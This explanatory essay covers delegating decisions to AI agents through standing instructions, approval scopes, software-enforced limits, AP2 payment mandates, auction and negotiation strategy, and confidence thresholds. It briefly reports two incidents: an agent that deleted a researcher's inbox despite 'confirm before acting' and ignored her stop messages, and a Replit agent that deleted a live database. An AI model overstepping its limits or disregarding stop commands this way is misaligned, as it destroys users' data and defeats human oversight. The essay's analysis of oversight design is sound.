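For such a decision, the agent can leave "ask me" off the list and have the organiser choose between "allow" and "never". This makes sense when a wrong choice either way would do less harm than interrupting her during the event, as with £15 of flowers. If a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, she should keep the option of being asked, provided she can answer in time. A forced choice can produce a rule that blocks something useful, so the agent should let her split a category in two if neither answer fits.

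If "ask me" stays on the list, the agent can show her what choosing it would involve. Yan suggests previewing some of the actions that would lead to a request and estimating how often they would come up. For example, the agent could say, "Last year this would have meant nine messages, seven of them while you were on stage." Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the person can cancel. The experiment didn't test either idea.

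Finally, the organiser can test a proposed rule on past events. Suppose she drafts "Buy anything a speaker wants, up to £40". Last year's messages and receipts contain nine requests from speakers that cost less than that. Seven were for things like adapters, batteries and printed handouts, which she would have approved. The other two were a taxi to a restaurant and a bottle of wine for a friend, which she would have refused. The agent should describe each request as it looked at the time and get her answer before it reveals how things turned out or what the rule would have done, since either could influence her.

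The replay gives her a rough value for *d*. The rule was wrong in two cases out of nine, and if each wrong purchase loses the equivalent of 6 minutes, *d* is about 1.3. If the rule takes 5 minutes to write and each live question takes 4, even this flawed draft is better than "ask me", because settling all nine requests in advance would have taken her the equivalent of 17 minutes, compared with 36 for answering them live.

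She can improve it by changing "anything a speaker wants" to "anything a speaker needs in order to present", which gives the right answer in all nine cases. But she chose the new wording to fit those cases, so they no longer test it fairly. Even nine new cases would be a small test, because a rule that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all nine right about once in every 13 attempts. If she has records from the year before last, she should try the new wording on those too.

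## Writing the standing instruction

Once the organiser has decided what should happen when a talk overruns, she has to put it in writing. Her first draft is "Deal with overruns". A helper who has worked with her for years might manage with that, but a new agent couldn't tell when an overrun begins, how much extra time it may give, or whether it may switch off a speaker's microphone.

### From "deal with overruns" to a full instruction

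Here is a version that the agent can follow:

> If a speaker is still talking at the scheduled end of a talk, show "Please finish" on the screen facing the stage. Ask whoever is waiting (the caterer before lunch, otherwise the next speaker) if they can wait ten minutes. If they can, give the speaker up to ten more minutes and then play the closing music. If they can't, or don't answer within two minutes, play the music straight away. Give extra time to at most two talks, and never switch off a microphone. Leave the discussions I am chairing to me. The aim is to serve lunch hot and start every speaker on time. This instruction ends at 17:30. The venue manager or I can suspend it by sending "hold". Log each use.

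Each part prevents a different problem:

| Part | In this instruction | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A speaker is still talking at the scheduled end | The agent guesses when to step in |
| Action | Show the message, ask who is waiting, then play music or give extra time | The agent picks its own method, such as cutting the sound |
| Limit on amount | Ten more minutes | One talk takes up the whole lunch break |
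| Limit on number | Two talks | Six short extensions add up to an hour |
| Limit on target | Talks, but not the organiser's discussions | The agent plays music over the organiser |
| Purpose | Hot lunch and punctual starts | The agent follows the wording when doing so helps nobody |
| Expiry | 17:30 | The agent interrupts a toast at the evening reception |
| Way to revoke | "Hold", from either of two people | A bad instruction runs all day while the organiser is on stage |
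| Record | A log entry for each use | Nobody knows afterwards whether the instruction worked |

The trigger has to be something the agent can observe, like the alarm codes on Garman's list. With a clock and a microphone, the agent can check whether a speaker is "still talking at the scheduled end", but not whether the speaker is "overrunning badly".

A limit on each use doesn't limit the total. The documentation of Dakota, a payment provider, describes the same problem with money. Each payee on an agent's approved list has a separate budget, so adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend even if the existing budgets stay the same. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the rule also has a ceiling on total spending or on the number of payments. It always allows the removal of a payee, because that can only reduce spending. The organiser can likewise let the venue manager suspend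 one of her instructions but reserve the right to widen it for herself.

Stating the purpose helps the agent notice when following the instruction would be a mistake. If someone in the audience has collapsed and the speaker is keeping the room calm, nobody would want closing music played to keep lunch on time. The agent can then set the instruction aside and use the organiser's default for cases she didn't list. Without a stated purpose, it would have only the wording to go on, which still covers this case.

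After the event, the organiser can count the overruns in the log to get a figure for next year's *n*. She can also mark the talks she would have handled differently, which gives her a better value for *d*.

### How broad to make the trigger

The trigger "If the last speaker of the morning is still talking at 12:30" is too narrow, since it would cover only one of last year's six overruns. "If a session is running late" is too broad. It would also apply to a speaker who started fifteen minutes late because the stream had failed, and the agent would play music over her before she had used her allotted time.

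Exact wording takes longer to write, as Kaplow observed of legal rules, so the organiser needs a way to tell when a broad trigger is good enough. One way is to look at last year's nine requests from speakers. With *d* at 1.3 minutes and a live question at 4 minutes, her draft rule, "Buy anything a speaker wants, up to £40", looked acceptable.

But the average obscures the two bad cases, the taxi and the wine, which lost 6 minutes each. If the rule covered only what a speaker needs in order to present, the agent would have to ask about both, and each question would take 4 minutes. Including 5 minutes to write the rule, the total would fall from 17 minutes to 13.

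So when the organiser thinks about widening a trigger, she should look only at the cases she would be adding. If the alternative is a live question, adding them pays when

chance that the instruction is wrong in those cases × loss when it is wrong < *k*.

With *k* at 4 minutes, she can accept a 40% chance of error if a mistake loses 10 minutes, but only a 2% chance if it loses 200. So a broad rule may be fine for adapters and batteries, but a rule about publishing recordings should be narrow.

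### One action, a plan, a session or a category

The organiser also sets the breadth of an instruction when she answers a question, often without noticing. Suppose that at 9:40 the agent asks to buy a £12 adapter from the shop next door. She could approve any of these:

| What she approves | Example | What else the agent may then do | When the approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | "Buy that adapter" | Nothing | After the purchase |
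| A plan | "Buy it, test the laptop, then move the talk to 11:00" | The steps she has read | After the last step |
| A session | "Buy what you need this morning" | Make any purchase before lunch | At lunch |
| A category | "Buy equipment when you need it" | Buy any equipment | When she withdraws it |

Approving a plan covers several actions but still lets her see each one first. It works less well if the plan changes. If the shop has sold out and the agent proposes ordering a new laptop instead, her approval shouldn't cover that. A session approval has a time limit but sets few limits on what the agent may do, while a category approval restricts the kind of action but not how long the approval lasts. She can combine them, as in "buy connecting cables and adapters until 17:30, up to £40 each and £120 in all".

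She can move from the top row of the table to the bottom with one tap on a "don't ask again" button. At 9:40 she approved one adapter from one shop at one price. That doesn't show whether she would also approve a £300 microphone, or a £12 bunch of flowers from the same shop, so the software has to decide which details mattered.

Yan describes two research systems that differ in how broadly they apply a past decision. Conleash reuses an approval only for the same tool, and only when the tool's inputs are within set bounds. Janus can turn one decision into a broader rule, but in a test with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

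Many developers choose very broad rules. According to Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). The 5% whose rules allowed any command gave the agent little more freedom than the 43% whose rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other commands.

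If those percentages are all shares of active users, about 97% of the people with a rule had one that allowed practically anything. If the 5% and 43% are shares of people with a rule, the figure is just under half. Anthropic doesn't specify which is right. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

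This may be because narrow rules leave gaps. A developer who allows one script gets another request as soon as the agent writes a second, whereas allowing all of Python stops the requests. The Python rule also looks narrower than it is because it names a single program.

Anthropic's newer automatic mode ignores these very broad rules, so that the commands they would have let through go to its automated check. Narrower rules still apply. The broad rules stay in the user's settings and take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

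The tendency goes beyond one product. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. They argue that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals keep widening what an agent may do, and that none of the systems had a principled way to narrow it. The organiser's simplest remedy is to have approvals expire. If every approval she gives during the conference ends that evening, one she gives hastily at 9:40 won't still apply at next year's event.

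### Limits in words and limits in software

In a 2026 incident that Yan recounts, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Her instruction had a clear trigger and a clear action, but it was only a request, so only the agent's interpretation of it could keep the agent from running the delete command. Her attempt to revoke the agent's permission failed in an equally serious way, because it was also a message that the agent had to read and obey.

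Wang, Li and Tian call the file of written rules that developers give a coding agent "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That seems too strong, since an agent that follows written rules most of the time is more useful than one with no rules. But the organiser can't rely on a written rule to stop the agent every time.

A limit in software works whether or not the agent cooperates. If the computer lets an agent read files in one folder only, it can compare every request with that folder and refuse the rest. The organiser can get similar protection with ordinary tools:

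| Limit | As a request | In software |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | "Don't spend more than £500" | A prepaid card with £500 on it |
| Recordings | "Don't publish anything without asking me" | An account that can upload videos but not make them public |
| Messages to attendees | "Check with me before emailing everyone" | A mailing list that holds each message until she releases it |
| Stopping the agent | "Stop when I say so" | A switch that freezes the card and closes the agent's accounts |

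Software can't enforce some limits. A payment system can check that a purchase is below £40, but not that a speaker needs it to present. The organiser has to rely on wording for limits like the second, so she should back them up with a hard limit. If the agent misjudges what speakers need, the prepaid card still caps the loss at £500.

Software can also fail to enforce a rule when it has to interpret what the agent is doing. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies rules such as "never delete". A language model labels each tool by what it can do, such as spend money or delete things. The program then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. It applies the strictest rule if several apply, and asks the user if none applies or the label is uncertain.

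Yan tested the labels on 100 tools, including many that were deliberately hard to classify. The model chose exactly the same set of action labels as human reviewers for 69% of the tools and agreed on the main action for 90%. If the model confidently labels a deletion tool as harmless, the "never delete" rule won't stop that tool. The labels also describe a tool in general, so the program treats deleting a scratch file the same as deleting all eight recordings.

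Enforcing a limit also doesn't help if the limit is too generous. Wang, Li and Tian cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database. They attribute the deletion to settings that let the agent change live data during a development task.

### Buying tickets with AP2

In payments, for example, software can enforce a whole instruction because several companies handle each purchase and any of them can refuse it. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents.

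In AP2, a mandate is a signed digital record of what the buyer has authorised. AP2 launched with Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. The current version, 0.2, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before a purchase has been chosen, and a closed one authorises a particular purchase.

AP2 is not yet a finished industry standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for passkeys, announced in April that Google had contributed the protocol and that FIDO's Payments Technical Working Group would review and develop it. The details may still change. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which covers AP2's use within a wider shopping protocol, AP2 is active only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support it.

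AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. She may be asleep or at work when the sale opens, and the tickets may be gone before she can answer a question. The purchase would go like this, based on the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*.

Before the sale:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants, and drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
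2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows her both drafts. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
3. The signed mandates include a code that ties them to her agent, so that no other agent can use them, and they should also have an expiry time. She can now leave.

When the tickets go on sale:

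4. The agent puts two tickets in a cart, and the merchant sends back a signed list of the exact items and the price.
5. The agent fills in a closed version of each mandate for this cart and signs it. The mandates contain a fingerprint of the merchant's list, so nobody can change the seats or the price afterwards without the change showing.
6. The credential provider, which holds the buyer's payment details, compares the purchase with her payment limits. If it passes, the provider issues a token that can pay for it.
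7. The merchant compares the cart with her limits on what to buy and requests the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
8. The merchant and the processor send signed receipts.

The buyer's wishes translate into limits as follows, using the types listed in the documentation and in AP2's *Payment Mandate*:

| What she wants | Limit in AP2 | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
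| Two tickets | A quantity of two | Merchant |
| Close to the main stage | A list of acceptable item codes | Merchant |
| From the official seller | Lists of allowed merchants and payees | Merchant and credential provider |
| No more than $1,000 | A maximum amount | Credential provider |
| Paid from a particular card | A list of allowed payment methods | Credential provider |
| On the day of the sale | Earliest and latest payment dates | Credential provider |

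For repeated purchases, she can also limit how often the agent buys, how many purchases it makes, and how much it spends in total. The organiser's £500 budget would need the limit on total spending, and whoever checks that limit has to keep a running total.

"Close to the main stage" is the hardest of these to express. AP2 has no limit for distance, so somebody has to turn the phrase into item codes, such as those for blocks A and B, before the buyer signs. She can't list the codes until the seller has published them. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but each needs an exact method for checking it, and "close" is too vague for that.

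Even a numeric limit can be misread. AP2 defines the maximum amount for a purchase in cents, so $1,000 is written as 100000, but one of the specification's examples has 100.50 in that field. If software confuses dollars and cents, a $1,000 limit could become $10 or $100,000, so the trusted surface should show the buyer the amount in dollars.

The companies, rather than the agent, check its compliance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires the companies to make their checks in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. A fake review may mislead the agent into choosing the worse of two acceptable blocks, but the agent shouldn't be able to spend $1,200.

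The checks, though, compare the purchase with the limits the buyer signed, not with what she wanted. If the agent's draft lists block K by mistake and she confirms it without reading, every check will pass, and the signed mandates and receipts will prove that she authorised seats she didn't want. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, presents such records as a way to settle what a user approved and whether the agent kept to it, but they don't show whether she approved the right thing.

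Sometimes no offer will satisfy the limits. If the agent finds no suitable tickets, the mandates expire unused. If it tries to buy two tickets for $1,100, the credential provider refuses to issue a token and returns a receipt with an error. If only one ticket is left, the merchant rejects the cart because the quantity is wrong. The agent may try another offer only after it receives the rejection. This stops it from buying two pairs of tickets at once, though in a fast sale it could miss the next pair while it waits.

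The merchant or the credential provider can also return an error that brings the buyer back to approve a particular cart herself, and the purchase then depends on her live response. She can make this less likely by deciding at setup what she would accept if her first choice sold out. If she would rather pay $1,100 for block C than miss the concert, she should include block C and raise the limit before she signs.

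## When rivals can react to a standing instruction

Whether the caterer can hold lunch doesn't depend on the organiser's written instructions, but a competing bidder, a venue negotiating its fee or a speaker who wants extra time may behave differently after learning or guessing what the agent will do. Their reaction can make a fixed instruction worse than deciding live, though sometimes it makes the instruction better.

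### Maximum bids in an auction

Suppose the ticket buyer from the AP2 example also wants a signed poster that is for sale in an ascending auction, where the auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder is left. She wants the poster for her wall, and it is worth $200 to her whatever anyone else thinks of it. Milgrom and Weber (1982) explain in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* that a bidder in her position should stay in until the price reaches $200, regardless of what the others do. So she can give her agent a maximum of $200 and let it bid without consulting her.

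This table shows her gain under three maximums, depending on when her last rival drops out:

| Last rival leaves at | Maximum $170 | Maximum $200 | Maximum $230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $185 | 0 | $15 | $15 |
| $215 | 0 | 0 | −$15 |
| $240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The $200 maximum is never worse than the others. Nothing she could see during the auction would change what the poster is worth to her, so she loses nothing by sleeping through it.

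She should still hide her maximum from the seller. If her last genuine rival drops out at $150, she should pay about $150. But a seller who knows her maximum is $200 could have a friend bid up to $199, or refuse to sell for less than $199, and her gain would shrink from $50 to $1. A rival who wants the poster for his own wall gains nothing from knowing her maximum, because his best policy is still to bid up to what the poster is worth to him.

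### When other bidders know something

Suppose she plans to resell the poster, and nobody is sure that the signature is genuine. Its value is then roughly the same for every bidder, but each estimates it differently. Economists call this a common value, as opposed to the private value of a poster for her own wall. Most real auctions involve some of both, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020).

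When an item is worth the same to every bidder, the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. Milgrom and Weber mention three petroleum engineers who blamed this curse for oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s.

In an ascending auction, a bidder can partly protect herself by watching the others. In Milgrom and Weber's model, she first works out what the item would be worth if every rival's estimate matched hers, and plans to stay in until the price reaches that value. When a rival leaves, she infers his estimate from the price at which he left and recalculates.

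For a simple example, suppose there are three bidders and the poster's resale value is the average of their estimates. Hers is $200, so she starts with a limit of $200. If the first rival leaves at price *p*, her new limit is (200 + 200 + *p*) / 3, because she still treats the remaining rival's estimate as equal to hers. Her rivals reason the same way. Here are two auctions that could follow:

| | First auction | Second auction |
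|---|---|---|
| Rivals' estimates | $110 and $230 | $173 and $176 |
| First rival leaves at | $110 | $173 |
| Her new limit | $170 | $191 |
| Other rival would leave at | $190 | $175 |
| Resale value | $180 | $183 |
| Her gain from watching | 0 | $8 |
| Her gain with a fixed $200 | −$10 | $8 |
| Her gain with a fixed $170 | 0 | 0 |

In the first auction, the early departure is a sign that somebody doubts the signature. An agent with a fixed maximum of $200 ignores it and pays $190 for a poster worth $180. A maximum of $170 avoids that loss but misses the bargain in the second auction.

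However, she doesn't have to be awake, because she could give the agent the formula instead of a number, and it would bid exactly as she would. This works only if the agent can see each rival leave, as Milgrom and Weber assume. Many online auctions don't show when bidders leave, and one who seems to have left may come back in the last minute.

In a Dutch auction, where the price starts high and falls until someone claims the item, she loses nothing by fixing her price in advance, even if she is unsure of the item's value. Before the poster is claimed, she can learn only that nobody has claimed it yet, and she can allow for that when she chooses her price. Since she pays the price she names, she should choose one below her estimate of the poster's value.

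The seller may gain more than the bidders do when bidders watch each other. Milgrom and Weber prove that the price in an ascending auction is, on average, at least as high as in a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. An ascending auction effectively becomes that kind of sealed auction if everyone sends an agent with a fixed maximum. Bidders who can learn from each other worry less about the winner's curse, so they bid more. Each bidder would like to watch the others, but the bidders as a group may be better off if they all use fixed maximums.

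Milgrom and Weber also find that a bidder's profit can depend more on keeping her information private than on its accuracy. In a sealed auction where the winner pays her own bid, two bidders who share the same good estimate can expect no profit, because competition between them eliminates it. A third bidder with a worse but private estimate may still profit. If the buyer has paid an expert to examine the signature, she should therefore guard the expert's report as carefully as her maximum bid.

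### Limits that the other side knows about

Revealing a limit can help a negotiator. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. One way is to send an agent whose instructions are hard to change and make sure the other side knows this.

Suppose the organiser wants an extra room that is worth £1,000 to her, and the venue would accept anything above £600. If they haggled freely, they might settle on £800, leaving her with a gain of £200. If her agent can't go above £650, and the venue's manager knows it, he takes the £650 rather than leave the room empty, and her gain rises to £350.

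The manager also has to believe the commitment. If he expects the agent to ring the organiser and come back with £750, he will refuse the first offer. So the seemingly harmless addition "ask me if they refuse" would undo the commitment. A prepaid card with £650 on it is more convincing, provided he doesn't think the organiser will top it up.

She could also be wrong about what he will accept. If his minimum is really £700, there is no deal and she loses the £200 she would have gained by haggling. The low limit is better only if the chance he accepts it is above 200/350, or about 57%. There is also no deal if the manager has committed to a limit of his own, such as never going below £700, even though both sides would gain from any price between £600 and £1,000.

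She should reveal only a limit that she has deliberately set low. If the manager learned that the agent may spend up to £1,000, he would ask for £1,000.

### Deciding later invites people to play for position

Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, analyse a similar problem for a regulator. More bank capital makes the banking system safer, but the regulator wants banks to hold more only if this isn't too expensive for them. Each bank knows its own costs, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator can set a rule in advance, or see how much capital the banks choose to hold and then decide how much to require. Waiting reveals something about the banks' costs, but the banks know that the regulator is watching.

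In an invented example, more capital at a single bank would benefit the public by 10. Raising it at the start would cost the bank 6 if its costs are low and 14 if they are high. Raising it later adds 5. If the regulator waits, a low-cost bank will hold little capital. Requiring more would then cost 11 for a benefit of 10, so the regulator gives up, even though the requirement would have been worth imposing at the start, when it would have cost only 6.

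A rule prevents this. If the regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the bank's costs are low, requiring more capital in advance has an expected value of 0.8 × (10 − 6) + 0.2 × (10 − 14) = 2.4, compared with zero for waiting. The regulator must be willing to enforce the rule even if the bank's costs turn out to be high. Kotowski and colleagues assume that it would be, because ignoring its announcement would hurt it in other ways.

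Waiting works better when there are many small banks, because no single bank can noticeably change the requirement by holding less capital. The regulator can therefore learn more about their costs from what they do together. Waiting is also more attractive when the regulator is very unsure of those costs, or when banks can adjust cheaply.

The organiser's speakers are more like the single bank. A speaker who knows that the agent will judge overruns on the day can save his main result for 12:29, when stopping him would disappoint 200 people. If he hears a week earlier that the closing music will start on time, he has a reason to present the result sooner. But the organiser's instruction also lets the agent give ten extra minutes to two talks, and if the speakers know that, some will plan to use them. So she should announce the finishing times but not mention the extra minutes.

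However, she can safely wait before deciding which workshop gets the largest room. One insincere sign-up won't affect the choice, though a sponsor who tells sixty employees to sign up might change it.

### Standing offers and better-informed traders

A limit order on a stock exchange is a standing instruction to buy or sell at a stated price or better. It stays open until someone trades against it, its owner cancels it, or it expires. Copeland and Galai's *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread* (1983) compares a dealer's posted prices to a free option given to other traders. Those traders can choose when to trade at the posted prices, and some will have newer information than the dealer.

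Suppose an investor leaves an order to buy a share at $50. In 95% of cases, the seller has ordinary reasons for selling and the investor gains $0.10. In the other 5%, the seller has just heard bad news about the company and the investor loses $4. The expected result is

0.95 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.095 − 0.20 = −0.105.

The order makes money 19 times out of 20 but still loses about ten cents per trade on average. The investor would break even if the share of bad trades fell to about 2.4%, or one in 41. Cancelling in time to avoid half of the bad trades would not quite be enough, because 95 good trades would bring in $9.50 and the remaining 2.5 bad ones would lose $10. The investor could also break even by offering a lower price, so that each ordinary trade gains about $0.21.

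A record of mostly successful trades can therefore be misleading, especially if it is short. When someone accepts the offer, the investor should take that as slightly bad news, just as the winner of an auction should take winning.

Watching the market constantly doesn't solve the problem if others react just as quickly. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the way exchanges process orders one at a time. If news arrives and nine equally fast firms try to trade against an outdated order while its owner tries to cancel it, the owner is first only one time in ten. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and match them together at a single price, for example every tenth of a second. An owner whose cancellation arrived within that interval would avoid the trade, and the other firms would have to compete on price instead of speed.

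An event organiser faces the same problem at a slower pace. If her agent advertises a sponsor's table for £300 and a famous speaker then joins the programme, a sponsor who hears the news before the agent does can buy the table at the old price. The agent needs to know about the speaker before sponsors do, but it doesn't have to withdraw the offer within a fraction of a second.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

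On 6 May 2010, many standing orders operated in market conditions they were not meant for. Staff at the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days later. Prices had already been falling because of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 pm, they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then quickly recovered. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 pm price, but others fell much further, and some traded at one cent.

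The regulators' staff suspected that stop-loss market orders had made some of these falls worse. The owner of a share trading at $50 might leave an order to sell if the price falls to $45. The order then becomes an instruction to sell at the best price available, however low. On a normal day that might be $44.90, but if most buyers have withdrawn, it might be $42. A sale at $42 would trigger orders with a stop price of $43, and those sales could push the price to $39 and trigger more orders.

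The instructions can set each other off without any rival planning it. Each owner's instruction may have been sensible for a market in which the others weren't selling at the same moment. Such a chain reaction was a hypothesis that the staff were still investigating. An owner can avoid selling at a penny by adding a lowest acceptable price, which turns the order into a stop-limit order. The owner may then be left holding the share as it keeps falling, and the staff thought that stop-limit orders might also have contributed to the instability.

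The one-cent trades involved another kind of standing order. Market makers, firms that had to offer both to buy and to sell, sometimes met this duty with stub quotes, which were offers at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept. When the serious offers disappeared, sell orders reached the stub quotes. The SEC later banned stub quotes (InvestmentNews, *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*, 2010). A standing instruction may take effect in a crisis even if its author expected it never to apply.

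One large trader in stock-index futures sold from about 2:32 to 2:51 pm, accounting for an average of 9% of trading volume in that period. It kept selling as prices fell and then recovered. CFTC and SEC staff note that this trader and others had made hedges of similar size before, so past success did not show that the approach was safe when other traders were withdrawing.

At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange CME paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. The safeguard pauses trading when the latest trade would trigger stop orders that could push the price outside a set range, in this case six points either way. The price rebounded after the pause, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

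Slowing trading on one exchange can also move the problem to others. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares so that more buyers could arrive. Some argued that this made matters worse by sending orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers, while others believed it worked as intended. The staff had not settled the question.

### Secrecy, expiry and suspension

The organiser can go through her sheet and ask what somebody else could gain by knowing each instruction. Here are four that involve people with interests of their own:

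| Instruction | Who should know it | When it lapses | What should suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid up to £200 for a used projector | Only the agent | When the auction ends | The seller changes the description |
| Pay no more than £650 for the extra room | The venue's manager | When she has to book a room elsewhere | Nothing that the manager controls |
| End talks on time | All the speakers | 17:30 | An emergency in the hall |
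| Sell a sponsor's table for £300 | All the sponsors | Each evening, unless she renews it | A programme change, or several sudden acceptances |

Expiry matters most for the sponsor's table, because sponsors can choose when to accept. Suppose the offer stays open for five days and the famous speaker is equally likely to join at any point in that time. If nobody reviews the price, it will be out of date for two and a half days on average. If the agent checks the programme every evening before renewing the offer, the average falls to half a day.

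A signal for suspending an instruction is most useful if it appears before the loss. The obvious signal here is a new speaker, but the agent may hear about it late. If nobody has wanted a table for a week and then three sponsors accept within an hour, they may have heard news that the agent hasn't. The agent can stop selling the remaining tables while it checks, but it may turn away a sponsor who had only been waiting to be paid.

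The room needs the opposite treatment. If the agent may go above £650 whenever the manager reports "strong interest from another customer", he will report it even when there is none. The organiser can still let the agent exceed the limit after events the manager can't fake, such as a second speaker confirming that she needs the room.

Whatever signal makes the agent suspend an instruction, it also needs to know what to do next, because the organiser may be on stage and unable to answer. For the sponsor's table, it can wait until her next break. An auction for a projector may close before then, so she has to decide at setup whether the agent should bid less or not bid at all if the description changes.

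## Preparing for situations nobody listed

However carefully the organiser prepares her sheet, something will happen that she didn't imagine. The agent can notice a gap, where no instruction covers the situation, but not a misfire, where an instruction applies but leads to the wrong action.

### Gaps and misfires

At 10:15, a delegate asks the agent for a private room where she can feed her baby. The agent looks on the sheet for an instruction about rooms for delegates and finds none, so it can tell that this is a gap. It can then ask the organiser or try the venue.

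At 11:00, a man without a ticket asks for a seat. The organiser has written, "If someone without a ticket turns up and there are free seats, let them in." There are free seats, so the agent lets him in. It doesn't know that he has been following one of the afternoon's speakers from event to event. The instruction has misfired, but the case looks ordinary to the agent, so it asks nothing, and its log entry looks like all the others.

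The instruction "ask me if you're unsure" therefore helps with the baby but not with the man. A day without questions is also little evidence that the advance decisions were good, because an organiser who widens her triggers until the agent stops asking may only have turned gaps into misfires.

### Estimating how much is missing

The organiser can use last year's records to estimate how often the agent will meet something new. Suppose they contain 40 decisions, which she sorts into kinds, such as "speaker overruns" and "laptop fits no cable". Six of the kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates that

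chance that the next decision is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / decisions recorded = 6/40 = 15%.

To see why, imagine removing one of the 40 decisions from the records. If it belongs to one of the six kinds that appear only once, the other 39 include no decision like it. So six of the 40 decisions would each have been new to someone who had seen only the other 39.

In symbols, if a kind of decision has probability *p*, the chance that it appears exactly once among *N* decisions is *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *N* gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), which is the chance that a decision is of a kind missing from the *N* − 1 before it. So when *N* is 40, the method is on average exactly right for someone with 39 past decisions and very nearly right for someone with 40.

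If this year's conference also brings 40 decisions, the organiser should expect about six to be of kinds that don't appear in her records. Her sheet may still cover some of these, because she also used a rehearsal and the agent's own plan to write it. For comparison, Apollo's planners missed about one problem in five.

The estimate assumes that conditions haven't changed, which is no longer true if the venue is new or a video stream is added. It also assumes that each decision arises independently from the same mix, which isn't true when a wifi failure raises four questions at once. The sample is small, so by luck alone she could easily have recorded three single cases or ten, which would have given 7.5% or 25%. The estimate also depends on how she sorts the decisions. If she counts "taxi for a speaker" and "train ticket for a speaker" as one kind, two of the six single cases merge, and the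 estimate falls to 10%.

The method also doesn't show how much harm the new cases would do. Five of the six might be as harmless as the request for a room.

### Acting on a doubtful match

Sometimes the agent thinks an instruction probably applies but isn't certain. Suppose the organiser has written, "If a workshop is cancelled, email everyone who signed up." The agent then hears a workshop leader tell a colleague, "We're off this afternoon." She may mean that the workshop is cancelled or that it starts this afternoon.

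Let *q* be the agent's confidence that the instruction fits. If the agent sends the email by mistake, sixty people will leave, a loss of 100 on the organiser's scale. Asking her costs 5. If acting on a correct match loses nothing, then by the test she used for broad triggers, the agent should act only when

(1 − *q*) × 100 < 5, or *q* > 0.95.

In general, the agent should act without asking when *q*, the probability that acting is right, exceeds 1 − *k*/*L*, where *k* is the loss from asking and *L* is the loss from acting wrongly.

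| Loss from a misfire | Act above this confidence if asking costs 5 | If asking costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | Always act |
| 20 | 75% | Always act |
| 100 | 95% | 80% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% |

The agent could also do nothing. If the workshop is cancelled and nobody sends the email, sixty people walk to an empty room and read a sign on the door, a loss of 20. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 20*q*, which is less than the loss from asking when *q* is below 25%. So the agent should ignore the remark when *q* is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 95%, and send the email when it is above 95%.

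*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives this pair of thresholds for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was between the two thresholds, LookOut asked the user, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Users could set the thresholds directly, or rate how good or bad each outcome would be and let the program calculate them.

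The thresholds depend on the circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should need more confidence before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should need less.

The middle range can also disappear. In the workshop example, asking is never the best choice at any level of confidence once a question costs more than about 16.7. If the organiser is on stage and a question costs 20, the agent should compare only acting and doing nothing. Acting is better when 100 × (1 − *q*) is less than 20*q*, which requires *q* to exceed 83%.

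All of this depends on *q* being right. Suppose the agent reports 96% confidence in one type of case but is right in only 80% of them. It will act every time, at an average loss of 20, when asking would have meant a loss of only 5. Changing the confidence threshold won't reliably fix this. The problem is worst for misfires because they look like good matches by definition, so the agent would have been nearly certain about the man at the door.

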